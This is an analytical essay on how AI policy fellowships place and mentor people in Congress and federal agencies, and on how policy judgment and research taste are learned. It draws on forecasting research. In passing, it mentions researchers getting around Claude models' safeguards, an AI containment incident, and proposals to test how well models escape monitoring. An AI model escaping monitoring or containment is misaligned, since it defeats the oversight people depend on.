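A real case from energy policy shows how uncertain these judgements are. In 2016 the American Nuclear Society, a scientific association that also lobbies, paid $60,000 to a fellow on the Senate energy committee. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) examined the Senate's files and reported in *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* that the fellow worked on a large energy bill that would have helped private companies test advanced reactors. The society endorsed the bill, and a senator publicly thanked the fellow for working on it. POGO thought the work appeared to break the rules, but couldn't tell which sections the fellow had worked on and didn't accuse the society of deliberately using the fellow to change the law. The society said it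 kept its distance from its fellows and complied with the rules.

POGO also searched the public files for the two forms required for each Senate fellow. It checked 230 placements from 2008 to 2018 listed in AAAS's alumni directory and found both forms for only 30% of them. For the 2017–18 class, the figure was 50%. These numbers predate Horizon, and the Senate may have improved since, but they are still the best reason to doubt that offices follow the written rules. The House had no comparable disclosure requirement and, as POGO noted, kept no records on fellows, so nobody could run the same check there.

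Conflict-of-interest rules also affect who can mentor a fellow. POGO places fellows in Congress and limits its contact with them to pay, personnel matters and administration. This stops POGO from lobbying through its fellows, but it also means its experts can't help them think through a bill. An AI fellowship that adopted the same policy would cut its fellows off from some of the people who know most about their subject. Those fellows would need a mentor outside both the sponsor and the host office, like the "auxiliary" mentor that AAAS tells fellows to find.

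### Routes into executive agencies

Agencies often need a formal agreement before an outsider can start. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets them borrow people from universities, state and local governments and some non-profits without going through normal federal hiring, as the Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement* explains. An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it for two more.

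Under the regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), an ordinary non-profit can lend staff only if one of its main functions is to provide services such as research, advice or education to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The borrowing agency has to certify this. The person must also have worked for the lender in a career position for at least 90 days, so a fellowship programme can't select a graduate and lend them to an agency a month later.

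The agency, the lender and the borrowed person then sign a written agreement. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency, says in its guidance that the agreement should cover the goals of the assignment, who supervises the person, who pays and how the lender will use what the person learns. The parties must amend it if the duties or the supervisor change significantly. Neither chamber of Congress requires this much. The agreement gives a fellow some protection if a new manager has other plans, but either side can end the assignment at any time.

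OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* also warns agencies against using these assignments to help people change careers, and against offering permanent jobs to the people assigned to them. This is awkward for any fellowship meant to start careers in government. Fellows can learn the work and make useful contacts, but they would presumably have to compete for a permanent job later through another route.

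Federal criminal law on conflicts of interest bars borrowed staff from taking part in a matter in which their home organisation has a financial interest. This prohibition is narrower than the Senate's, because a non-profit can care about a regulation without having money at stake in it. Agencies' own conduct rules also apply.

Another way to avoid a private funder is for the government to hire the fellow. In its defence authorisation act for 2020, Congress allowed the Department of Defense to create a one-year Technology and National Security Fellowship, with posts in the department or in congressional offices that work on defence. Moore (2021) said in *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* that its designers had modelled it on TechCongress, which Moore founded. The government treats these fellows as its own employees. They may still have to avoid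 some subjects. For example, the Senate ethics committee says that a naval officer on a fellowship shouldn't work on issues that could particularly benefit the officer's own position.

Daily work also differs between Congress and agencies. A congressional fellow may have to brief a lawmaker for a hearing the next day, and the fellow's memo often passes through only one or two people before reaching the lawmaker. In an agency, a draft typically goes through several managers, lawyers and other offices, and a rule may take longer to finish than the fellowship lasts. An agency fellow can learn how officials settle the details that make a policy work, but may leave before seeing whether the policy works. A congressional fellow sees more decisions, though usually only the part of each one that happens in Congress. TechCongress warns that fellows rarely get a law passed during their term, and it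 defines success mainly by what they learn.

Security clearance can restrict both kinds of placement. TechCongress fellows don't need a clearance, but committees that handle classified material may be reluctant to host fellows without one. In 2021 Moore asked Congress to let offices sponsor clearances for fellows. In an agency, the clearance check may delay access to meetings and documents, and a two-month delay would take up a sixth of a one-year placement. AAAS presumably wants mentors to start the check early to limit such delays.

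The Talos Fellowship in Brussels avoids many of these problems by placing people in think tanks and similar organisations. Its fellows can study an EU law and argue for changes to it without being bound by a legislature's rules on outside pay. Their supervisors' main job is policy analysis, so comments on a draft are likely to teach a fellow something about research. But fellows see less of how officials reach a decision, which is the main thing a government office can teach.

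### Supervisors with another job to do

Every programme here depends on someone whose main job is something else. A legislative director has to prepare a lawmaker for votes, and an agency manager has to get rules and reports out. If a deadline clashes with a fellow's half-hour meeting, the deadline will usually take priority. The AAAS pledge more or less allows for this by requiring the fellow to arrange the meetings and warning that the mentor may be busy. Interviews with fellows and supervisors are a better guide than any handbook to how often the meetings happen.

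The supervisor may also know little about the fellow's subject. In 2021 Moore estimated that fewer than 20 of nearly 3,500 legislative staff in Congress had a background in technology. Moore had been a staffer without one, and before a House vote on a cybersecurity bill in 2013 could find nobody in Congress to explain what it meant to anonymise data, and ended up asking a technology company's lobbyist. A supervisor without a technical background can tell an AI specialist that a memo is too long, or that the committee's chair will never accept the proposal, but is much less likely to notice that the memo's technical argument is wrong. Placements are therefore better suited to teaching policy judgment than research taste, and the fellow needs technical colleagues elsewhere.

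Moore asked Congress to train staff to interview and manage fellows, because people who arrive mid-career may need to be managed differently from those who began there as interns. The training seems inexpensive, but it would help most if the same supervisors took fellows repeatedly. TechCongress doesn't normally let an office host its fellows two years in a row, because ethics rules say fellows shouldn't replace paid staff. The policy discourages offices from relying on free labour, but it also means a supervisor who has just learned to manage a TechCongress fellow usually has to wait at least a year before managing another.

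## Theory: how policy judgment differs from technical research taste

A placement seems better suited to teaching policy judgment, and a research fellowship to teaching research taste. How much this matters depends on how different the two skills are. If they are nearly the same, a good researcher could learn policy judgment from a few briefings, and a newcomer could learn either skill from either kind of mentor. Most writing on this comes from practitioners and theorists. It helps explain what the skills consist of, but it is poor evidence of how well anyone teaches them.

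### What research taste consists of

Neel Nanda, who studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs (a field called interpretability) and mentors newcomers to the field, has given a detailed account of research taste. He uses the term for the intuitions and judgement behind every open-ended decision in a project. People often use it more narrowly, to mean a knack for choosing good problems.

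The researcher first chooses a problem and has to guess whether it is both important and solvable. They then run quick experiments and decide which odd results deserve another week. Later, they have to know what evidence would settle the question. Suppose a model gets worse at answering geography questions after an experimenter disables one of its components. The component may store geographical facts, or disabling it may damage everything the model does. A researcher with good taste looks for a test where the two explanations predict different results, such as checking whether the model's arithmetic also gets worse. Finally, the researcher has to decide which claim the evidence supports and what to leave out of the paper.

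Nanda describes taste as partly gut feeling and partly explicit knowledge of the field, which can support or overrule that feeling. Researchers also need a sense of what the field needs and enough conviction to continue when experiments fail. Nanda warns that people generally become confident well before they become accurate.

Talent helps, but Nanda thinks people learn most of their taste, and compares the process to training a neural network on very few examples. A mentor supplies more examples by saying right away that an idea is weak, which the research itself might take months to show. Before asking a mentor which of two experiments to run, the newcomer should predict the mentor's answer and reasons, then look closely at any difference.

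This is one practitioner's view of a young field that has no standard method. Nanda also expects taste to transfer poorly between fields, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the account to policy.

### What policy judgment consists of

A proposal first needs someone with the authority to act on it. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary framework for national security assessments of frontier models and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). That month, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for two of its Claude models because researchers had found ways around their safeguards. Congress had given the department no general power to license AI models, but the department could already control exports.

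A newcomer who had read only the executive order might have concluded that the government couldn't restrict a model. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing a "de facto" licensing system. The administration hadn't published the framework behind it, so it was unclear which models the system covered. Advisers who can talk to the officials involved have an advantage in that situation.

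The moment also has to be right. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, is the classic account of this and draws on interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy. It describes three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they should fix. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone wants them. The political stream consists of elections, changes of administration and shifts in public mood. A policy window opens when a change in the problem or the politics gives a ready proposal a chance, and it usually closes soon. Some windows are predictable, such as the expiry of a law that Congress has to renew, while others follow a disaster.

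The FRONTIER Act, a bill on the oversight of frontier models, provided a small example in August 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced it on 23 July. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, another representative wanted to add language on containing models and have a committee take up the bill in September. The incident drew attention to the problem, and a bill that could include a solution already existed. A researcher who began studying containment only that month would probably have been too late.

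Brundage linked timing to two other theories. Punctuated equilibrium is the idea that policy stays much the same for long periods and then changes in bursts. The Collingridge dilemma is that people can most easily change a technology while it is new, when they know least about its effects. Brundage advised newcomers to write some short, informal pieces, partly because these are easier to finish while they are still useful. But policy windows are much easier to identify afterwards. An adviser who wrongly said one was open can blame the failure on tactics, which is one reason this kind of judgement is hard to calibrate.

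Policy judgment also involves predicting who will oppose a measure and what would change their minds. Drafters can sometimes leave potential opponents out of a bill's scope. A draft that circulated in June 2026 focused on developers of frontier models and left out most companies that merely deploy AI, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). This gives many companies less reason to lobby against it.

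An agency also has to be able to carry out the measure. Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft before Congress in early December, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models themselves. The other two serious bills, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent organisations for testing, according to Hashim and colleagues. Direct testing would probably give the government better information, but the government would have to recruit people who can do it. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is a long time in AI.

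Finally, policy judgment includes deciding whether a partial win is worth taking. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. *Regulating the Frontier*, a 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. Bullock faced a harder choice over the Great American AI Act, and judged it harmful on balance despite its strengths. A partial win can give an agency staff and experience that a later law builds on, but it can also use up the opportunity to pass a stronger one. People who agree on the facts may still disagree about whether to take it.

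### How the two skills differ

A research project succeeds if it finds out something true that other researchers didn't know, which can be a negative result. A policy project succeeds if an institution acts differently and the change does some good. An accurate memo that nobody uses has failed, but a memo with weak reasoning sometimes succeeds because it leads officials to adopt a good measure.

Other researchers judge technical research, and they can often check the data or repeat the experiment. They may be wrong for years, but they are mostly trying to answer the same question as the author. A policy proposal has to get past people with different aims, such as a committee chair, an agency's lawyers and the companies that would have to comply. None of them needs to think it is the best option, and a senator might support it because it helps an employer in their state. Policy researchers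 at think tanks are in an awkward position because colleagues judge whether their papers are right, while officials judge whether the papers are useful.

Mistakes in research are usually easy to undo. A researcher drops a bad hypothesis and loses a few weeks, although a mistake in a very large training run is expensive. A bad law can last for decades if the people who benefit from it defend it. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan presented in June proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the federal standard had proved weak, states might have had to wait to fix it. Drafters can make some mistakes easier to correct, though. According to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), the July bill applied to models above a certain amount of training compute and let officials adjust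 that threshold by rule. Rejecting a bill is often reversible too, since legislators can reintroduce it in the next Congress.

The right answer also depends much more on timing in policy than in technical research, where the election calendar doesn't affect whether part of a neural network stores geographical facts. In July the FRONTIER Act's sponsors still wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By 4 December, none of the three serious bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues considered this a remarkable change in what was politically acceptable. Someone who learned in June what could pass would have been out of date within six months.

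### Why people learn both by watching

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge in 1966 by saying that "we can know more than we can tell." People can recognise a face among thousands, for example, without being able to explain how. Polanyi also argued that apprentices pick up rules from watching a master that the master doesn't consciously know. If he is right, asking experts for their rules isn't enough, because they will leave some out without noticing.

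Research taste fits this description well. A paper reports the experiment that worked and rarely mentions the ones the author dropped, or why. Someone who works beside the author sees the options before the author chooses among them.

Policy work has the same problem, and people also choose not to write down some things they could. A legislative director may know that two committee chairs can't stand each other, or that a company's loudest objection is only a bargaining position, and would not put either in a memo that might leak. This knowledge is confidential rather than tacit, but newcomers acquire it in much the same way, by attending meetings and talking to people who trust them. Access to the right people therefore probably matters even more in policy than in research.

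Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Intuition and Taste in the Age of AI*, a reflective essay rather than a study, says that people develop taste partly by watching how a mentor balances scientific rigour with political reality, an example close to AI policy. They can then keep what suits them and ignore the rest. The essay also warns that experience can train people on noise as easily as on signal. One remedy it suggests is to write down, after a contentious meeting, when the conversation shifted and what someone did about it.

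Nanda's advice about predicting a mentor's answer would work here too. Before a meeting with committee staff, a fellow could write down which part of a proposal the staff will object to, then compare notes with the supervisor afterwards. This takes about five minutes, which matters when the supervisor has another job.

### An example: should training compute trigger a federal review?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform to train a model. For the main stage of training, a common estimate is:

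C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values), and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the model processes. If the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N includes only those. A model with a trillion parameters would reach about 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, after processing 17 trillion tokens.

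On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A researcher would quickly see that a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models each year, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations would need only a ninth of that two years later, so lowering the threshold tenfold would make up for only about two years of progress.

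A careful researcher would also notice that the disclosure covers only "most" Claude models. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took the disclosure as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user replied that, given this wording, Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. If they did, a threshold of 10²⁶ would still cover the most important models, at least for now.

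The researcher might propose a different trigger. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan tested this by comparing models with nearly the same loss. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index of AI capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, and scored only 137. A limit set between those losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

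Comparing the scores of models with the same loss is a good example of knowing what evidence would settle a question. If loss were a reliable guide to capability, those scores should have been similar. Kaplan preferred to combine a capability score with checks on how well a model can escape monitoring and on how far AI is already speeding up AI research.

A policy adviser would then ask who could measure capability well enough for a law to depend on it. A developer can calculate compute before training starts, but can test a model's capabilities only once it exists. The capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a post from the evaluation group METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

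Capability also has no agreed unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that there is no existing scale on which one extra point always means the same amount of extra capability. This matters less for a simple threshold, which only has to rank models correctly, than for the SAFE AI Act, which would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Enforcing that limit requires a scale with equal steps.

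Next, the adviser would look for legal authority. The Center already evaluates frontier models, so it is an obvious candidate to run the tests. But the framework in the June executive order is voluntary, so mandatory testing of every frontier model would probably need a new law.

But without the researcher, the adviser might well keep the threshold at 10²⁶. The number is precise, a court could apply it, and it had already appeared in a bill with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Lowering it would also provoke opposition. In October, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a 10²⁵ threshold in a draft bill from Anthropic, saying the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

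On 30 November Sacks added that a 10²⁵ threshold could impose costs on smaller developers and was about a hundredth of the leading models' compute (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). An adviser who heard this could reasonably have thought that 10²⁶ was already a strict threshold. Four days later, Kaplan's disclosure showed that a 10²⁶ threshold would miss most of the year's Claude models.

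Compute is also harder for outsiders to observe than the adviser might assume. AI companies usually keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. An agency would have to trust the developer's own number unless the law gave it access to the records.

The researcher and the adviser could write something better together. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for the models of large developers, IT之家 reported. A bill could require a large developer to notify the Commerce Department when a model passes that threshold, counting reinforcement learning, and to let evaluators test it. Whether the model needs a full review would depend on the test results, and the department could change the threshold by rule. Limiting the duty to large developers answers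 part of Sacks's objection, although start-ups might still worry about becoming large enough to be covered. A duty to notify is also closer to existing state transparency laws than a licence would be, so it would probably attract less opposition.

They would still have to decide when to push for it, and they couldn't work that out from calculations about compute. In early December the SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer, and Obernolte had not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues expected Democrats to take over Congress in January. Waiting might produce a stronger bill, or it might lose the few Republicans who were interested.

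### Is policy judgment just research taste plus local knowledge?

Many of the adviser's questions look factual. Anyone can look up which agency has authority, and a prediction that a senator will object is an ordinary hypothesis. Research taste already includes knowledge of a particular field, so perhaps an able researcher only has to learn a new field.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, lend this view some support. They drafted a definition of the computing work that improves AI capabilities, so that a law or a voluntary commitment could restrict it. They wanted the definition to hold up if companies relabelled their work to avoid the restrictions, and they wanted reasonable experts to mostly apply it the same way. Where the boundary was unclear, they preferred to restrict too much rather than too little. A good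 researcher's habit of looking for ways an argument can fail is clearly useful for writing rules.

Political opponents react to what an adviser does. Circulating a draft bill gives its opponents time to organise, so the adviser has to decide whom to tell first and what to keep back. A technical researcher doesn't change a neural network by publishing a hypothesis about it. Local knowledge alone also isn't enough to decide whether to accept a partial win, because that depends on how much someone values a weak law now compared with the chance of a better one later.

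Zwetsloot's experience of hiring for CSET also counts slightly against the objection, though it is only one employer's impression. If policy people's advantage were only knowing more facts, technical recruits should have been able to catch up quickly, but Zwetsloot often found it easier to teach policy people the basics of AI than to teach technical people policy. A better test would give researchers and experienced congressional staff the same briefing on several bills, then compare their predictions of what happened to each. If the researchers did equally well, the objection would be mostly right about prediction, but it would still not account for the choice of what to accept.

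### Is it a polite name for conformity?

Policy judgment may mostly mean knowing what powerful people will accept. A fellow in a Senate office may learn within a day whether the boss likes a memo but never learn whether the policy would have worked. After a year, the fellow could be very good at pleasing the boss and no better at designing policy. A mentor who learned the job that way would teach it the same way, and fellows who need a reference have little reason to argue.

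Policy judgment, by definition, includes knowing whether a measure would work, so an adviser who backed the 10²⁶ threshold only because it was acceptable would have shown poor judgment. This reply is correct but not quite sufficient, because an office can reward conformity however policy judgment is defined.

A stronger reply is that people who only follow what is acceptable are bad at predicting how it will change. In June 2026 the executive order ruled out mandatory licensing. By December the MONITOR Act had proposed it, and Hashim and colleagues thought the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. A mentor who told fellows in June not to waste time on licensing would have given them bad advice, even if the only aim was to be useful to people in power.

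Kingdon's theory also gives specialists a reason to work on ideas that politicians don't want yet. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) makes this case for proposals to control the speed of AI development, arguing that if nobody works out good mechanisms in advance, policymakers will turn to a flawed one when they become alarmed. Brundage told newcomers who found their work boring that they might not be pushing hard enough at the Overton window, the range of policies that mainstream politics treats as acceptable.

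Newcomers can check a prospective mentor for conformity by asking which policy the mentor thinks is right but can't pass now, and what would have to change before it could. Someone with policy judgment should be able to answer both questions. A mentor who can't think of any such policy may have stopped distinguishing what is right from what is acceptable.

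## Theory and experiments: learning from slow and ambiguous feedback

Twenty years in policy may have improved a mentor's judgement, as a newcomer who picks that mentor assumes, or may mostly have made the mentor more confident. *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, reports that researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that people become expert decision-makers only under particular conditions. Much of AI policy doesn't meet those conditions.

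### When experience makes people better

The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders and admired expert intuition, while Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting experts' mistakes. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded that intuition can be trusted only when the situation contains reliable cues to what will happen, which they call validity, and the expert has had long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

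Nurses in neonatal intensive care could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers pieced together the cues by asking the nurses about particular babies, then used those cues to train new nurses. Some of the cues were not yet in the medical literature. A fellow can use the same method by asking about the last bill a mentor held back, rather than how to tell when a bill is ready. The general question will probably get a platitude, but the specific one may bring out what the mentor noticed.

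People can learn despite uncertainty if they get enough feedback. Poker players often lose with good hands, but they play enough hands to learn which bets pay. Confidence is a poor sign that someone has learned. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed officer candidates and felt sure how each would turn out. Results from the officer school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt he understood each candidate.

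The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if the feedback is accurate and plentiful, and wicked if it is poor, misleading or missing. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) gives the example of a New York doctor in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid early. He felt patients' tongues and predicted typhoid, and he was always right because his unwashed hands were spreading the disease.

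AI policy is a wicked learning environment in three ways. Outcomes come late. Because of the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay, a fellow who worked on the bill would probably have left before most of it took effect. Outcomes also have many causes. If AI incidents became rarer after a licensing law, the law might have worked, or companies might have improved their safeguards anyway. And nobody sees what the rejected option would have done. Hogarth and his co-authors describe a manager who hires only applicants with high test scores and so never learns how the low scorers would have performed. A legislative director who talks a senator out of an amendment has the same problem, as does a fellowship that turns down 199 of every 200 applicants.

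Mentors can also make their own predictions come true. In the hiring example, the chosen candidates may do well partly because the company gives them excellent mentors. Similarly, if a mentor decides in the second week that a fellow has good judgement, that fellow may get better assignments and more introductions, and their success a year later will seem to confirm the mentor's first impression.

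Most professionals are expert at some parts of their job and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable but bad at spotting fraud. Neither they nor their colleagues can easily see where the skill stops. A staff director who mentors a fellow gets hundreds of quick reactions from committee chairs over a career, but may see only a handful of laws succeed or fail. The fellow should therefore trust the mentor more on what the chair will accept than on what will work, even if the mentor sounds equally sure of both.

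### How many calls it takes to show skill

Suppose a fellow makes yes-or-no calls, such as whether a committee will take up a bill before the summer recess, and gets 60% right. A coin would get 50%. The standard error measures how far luck typically moves such a percentage. For n tosses of a coin, it is:

standard error = 0.5 ÷ √n

A common rule of thumb is to take a gap seriously once it reaches two standard errors. Here the gap is 0.10, so 2 × 0.5 ÷ √n must equal 0.10, which gives n = 100. Even with 100 resolved calls, a fellow whose true accuracy is 60% would fall short of two standard errors nearly half the time by chance.

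A year-long placement yields far fewer predictions. As a rough guess, a fellow makes one or two serious predictions a month, and some resolve only after the fellow has left, so about 15 might resolve in time. With 15 predictions, two standard errors come to 26 percentage points, and the fellow would need to get 12 right to do detectably better than chance. Collecting 100 at that rate would take almost seven years. These predictions are also about what politicians will do. There may well be none about whether a measure worked that resolve within the year.

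Small predictions add up faster, and two a week would reach 100 in a year. But if ten of them concern the same bill, they will tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less evidence than ten independent predictions would.

### How well political experts predict

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting enough predictions to get past this problem. According to Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, and experts rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. For example, a government might lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. WNYC Studios' *The guessing game* puts the total at 284 experts and more than 82,000 predictions. Other accounts give 28,000, probably because they count each question once instead of counting each outcome.

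*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert's predictions were only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Accuracy depended on the experts' style of thinking, while qualifications and access to classified information made little difference. "Hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything and often called events certain or impossible, did worse than chance. "Foxes", who drew on many sources and doubted themselves more, did modestly better than chance. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the best foxes' predictions explained 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with less than 7% for the worst hedgehogs.

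Kahneman and Klein concluded that nobody can learn to make long-term political forecasts, because the environment offers almost no reliable cues to learn from. This is a reason to discount a mentor's view of where AI politics will be in ten years, however senior the mentor. It is a weaker reason to discount a staffer's view of next month's committee vote, which is much nearer and involves a few people the staffer knows.

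### A randomised experiment on training

Short-range forecasting proved easier to learn. In 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began sponsoring a tournament in which five university groups competed to predict world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment within one of these groups, the Good Judgment Project.

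The forecasters were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. In the first year the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 of them to nine conditions. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see others' predictions, and some worked in teams. Within each arrangement, a third received no training, a third learned to think through scenarios and a third learned to reason about probability. The training took about 45 minutes. The probability version taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence.

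The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here fᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to outcome i, and oᵢ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Suppose a fellow gives a 70% chance that a committee will vote on a bill by June. If the committee votes by then, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. If it doesn't, the score is 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. A forecast of 50% scores 0.50 whether or not the committee votes.

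Exaggerating confidence worsens a fellow's average score under this rule. If the true chance is 70%, a fellow who says so will score 0.42 on average. A fellow who says 90% to sound decisive will score 0.02 when right and 1.62 when wrong, for an average of 0.50, the same as someone who knows nothing and says 50%.

Probability training helped modestly. Among people who worked alone in the first year, it lowered the average score from 0.44 to 0.40 in a question's first week, and from 0.31 to 0.29 in its last. The training took only 45 minutes, and its benefit lasted for the whole eight-month season. Waiting until the last week helped about three times as much as training did, but advisers often can't wait. Teams also beat people who worked alone.

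In the second year the researchers put the top 2% into elite teams of "superforecasters", who scored 0.25 in the first week and 0.07 in the last. Since the researchers chose them for their results, their lead reflects talent and effort as well as the benefit of working with other strong forecasters. They revised their forecasts more often, making 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Their continued success suggests that skill played a part. The project later reported in *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) that individual differences were surprisingly consistent across 743 people and more than 150,000 forecasts.

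One forecasting question shows why a method shouldn't be judged by a single case. Forecasters estimated the probability that a clash involving government forces would kill someone in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the historical rate, and sensibly lowered their estimates as time passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored a very poor 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. A fellow who learned from that question alone would conclude that training makes forecasts worse.

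The experiment had no mentors, so it is evidence for short courses, teamwork and keeping score, but not direct evidence about one-to-one guidance. Its questions also differed a good deal from policy advice. A typical one was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days and had definite answers that didn't depend on anything the forecaster did. Even so, the average participant answered only 48 in the first year and 65 in the second, although their answers were probabilities, which carry more information than yes-or-no calls.

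An adviser mostly needs to know what a measure would cause. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) distinguishes this from a conditional forecast, which predicts what will happen if some event occurs. Suppose Congress passes a licensing law only if AI incidents have become frightening. Incidents might then be more common in the years after such a law than in years without one, even if the law prevents many of them. A forecaster could predict this correctly and still give bad advice about the law. Researchers can't score causal forecasts directly against outcomes, because they can't rerun the same years without the law. Those at the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, are getting around this with the strategy game *Freeciv*, where they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

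### Experts' record on AI

Questions about AI also resolve slowly. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasting questions about AI progress, and only 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023 (Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*).

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, including AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) covers the first 38 of 172 questions to resolve. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that predicted no change. Short-run accuracy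 also had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. A mentor who predicts next year's benchmarks well may therefore be no better than anyone else at predicting whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

Researchers continued to underestimate AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026, and that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Some forecasts were too fast. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in their own unusually fast scenario, an estimate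 they later raised to 75%.

Mentors who formed their sense of AI's pace a few years ago are likely to advise fellows to prepare too late. But Todd's review also shows how a forecaster can learn from mistakes. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. Reviewing the written forecasts, Todd found that they had hedged between an old, slower trend and a new, faster one, and had misread how benchmark scores rise. Todd reports making more accurate forecasts after correcting these two errors. This is one person's account, but the errors would have been hard to find if Todd had only vaguely remembered being "fairly optimistic".

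### What mentors use instead of outcomes

Outcomes arrive too late for a fellow to learn much from them, so mentors rely on quicker signals. A fellow can do better on most of these signals simply by learning what the mentor likes.

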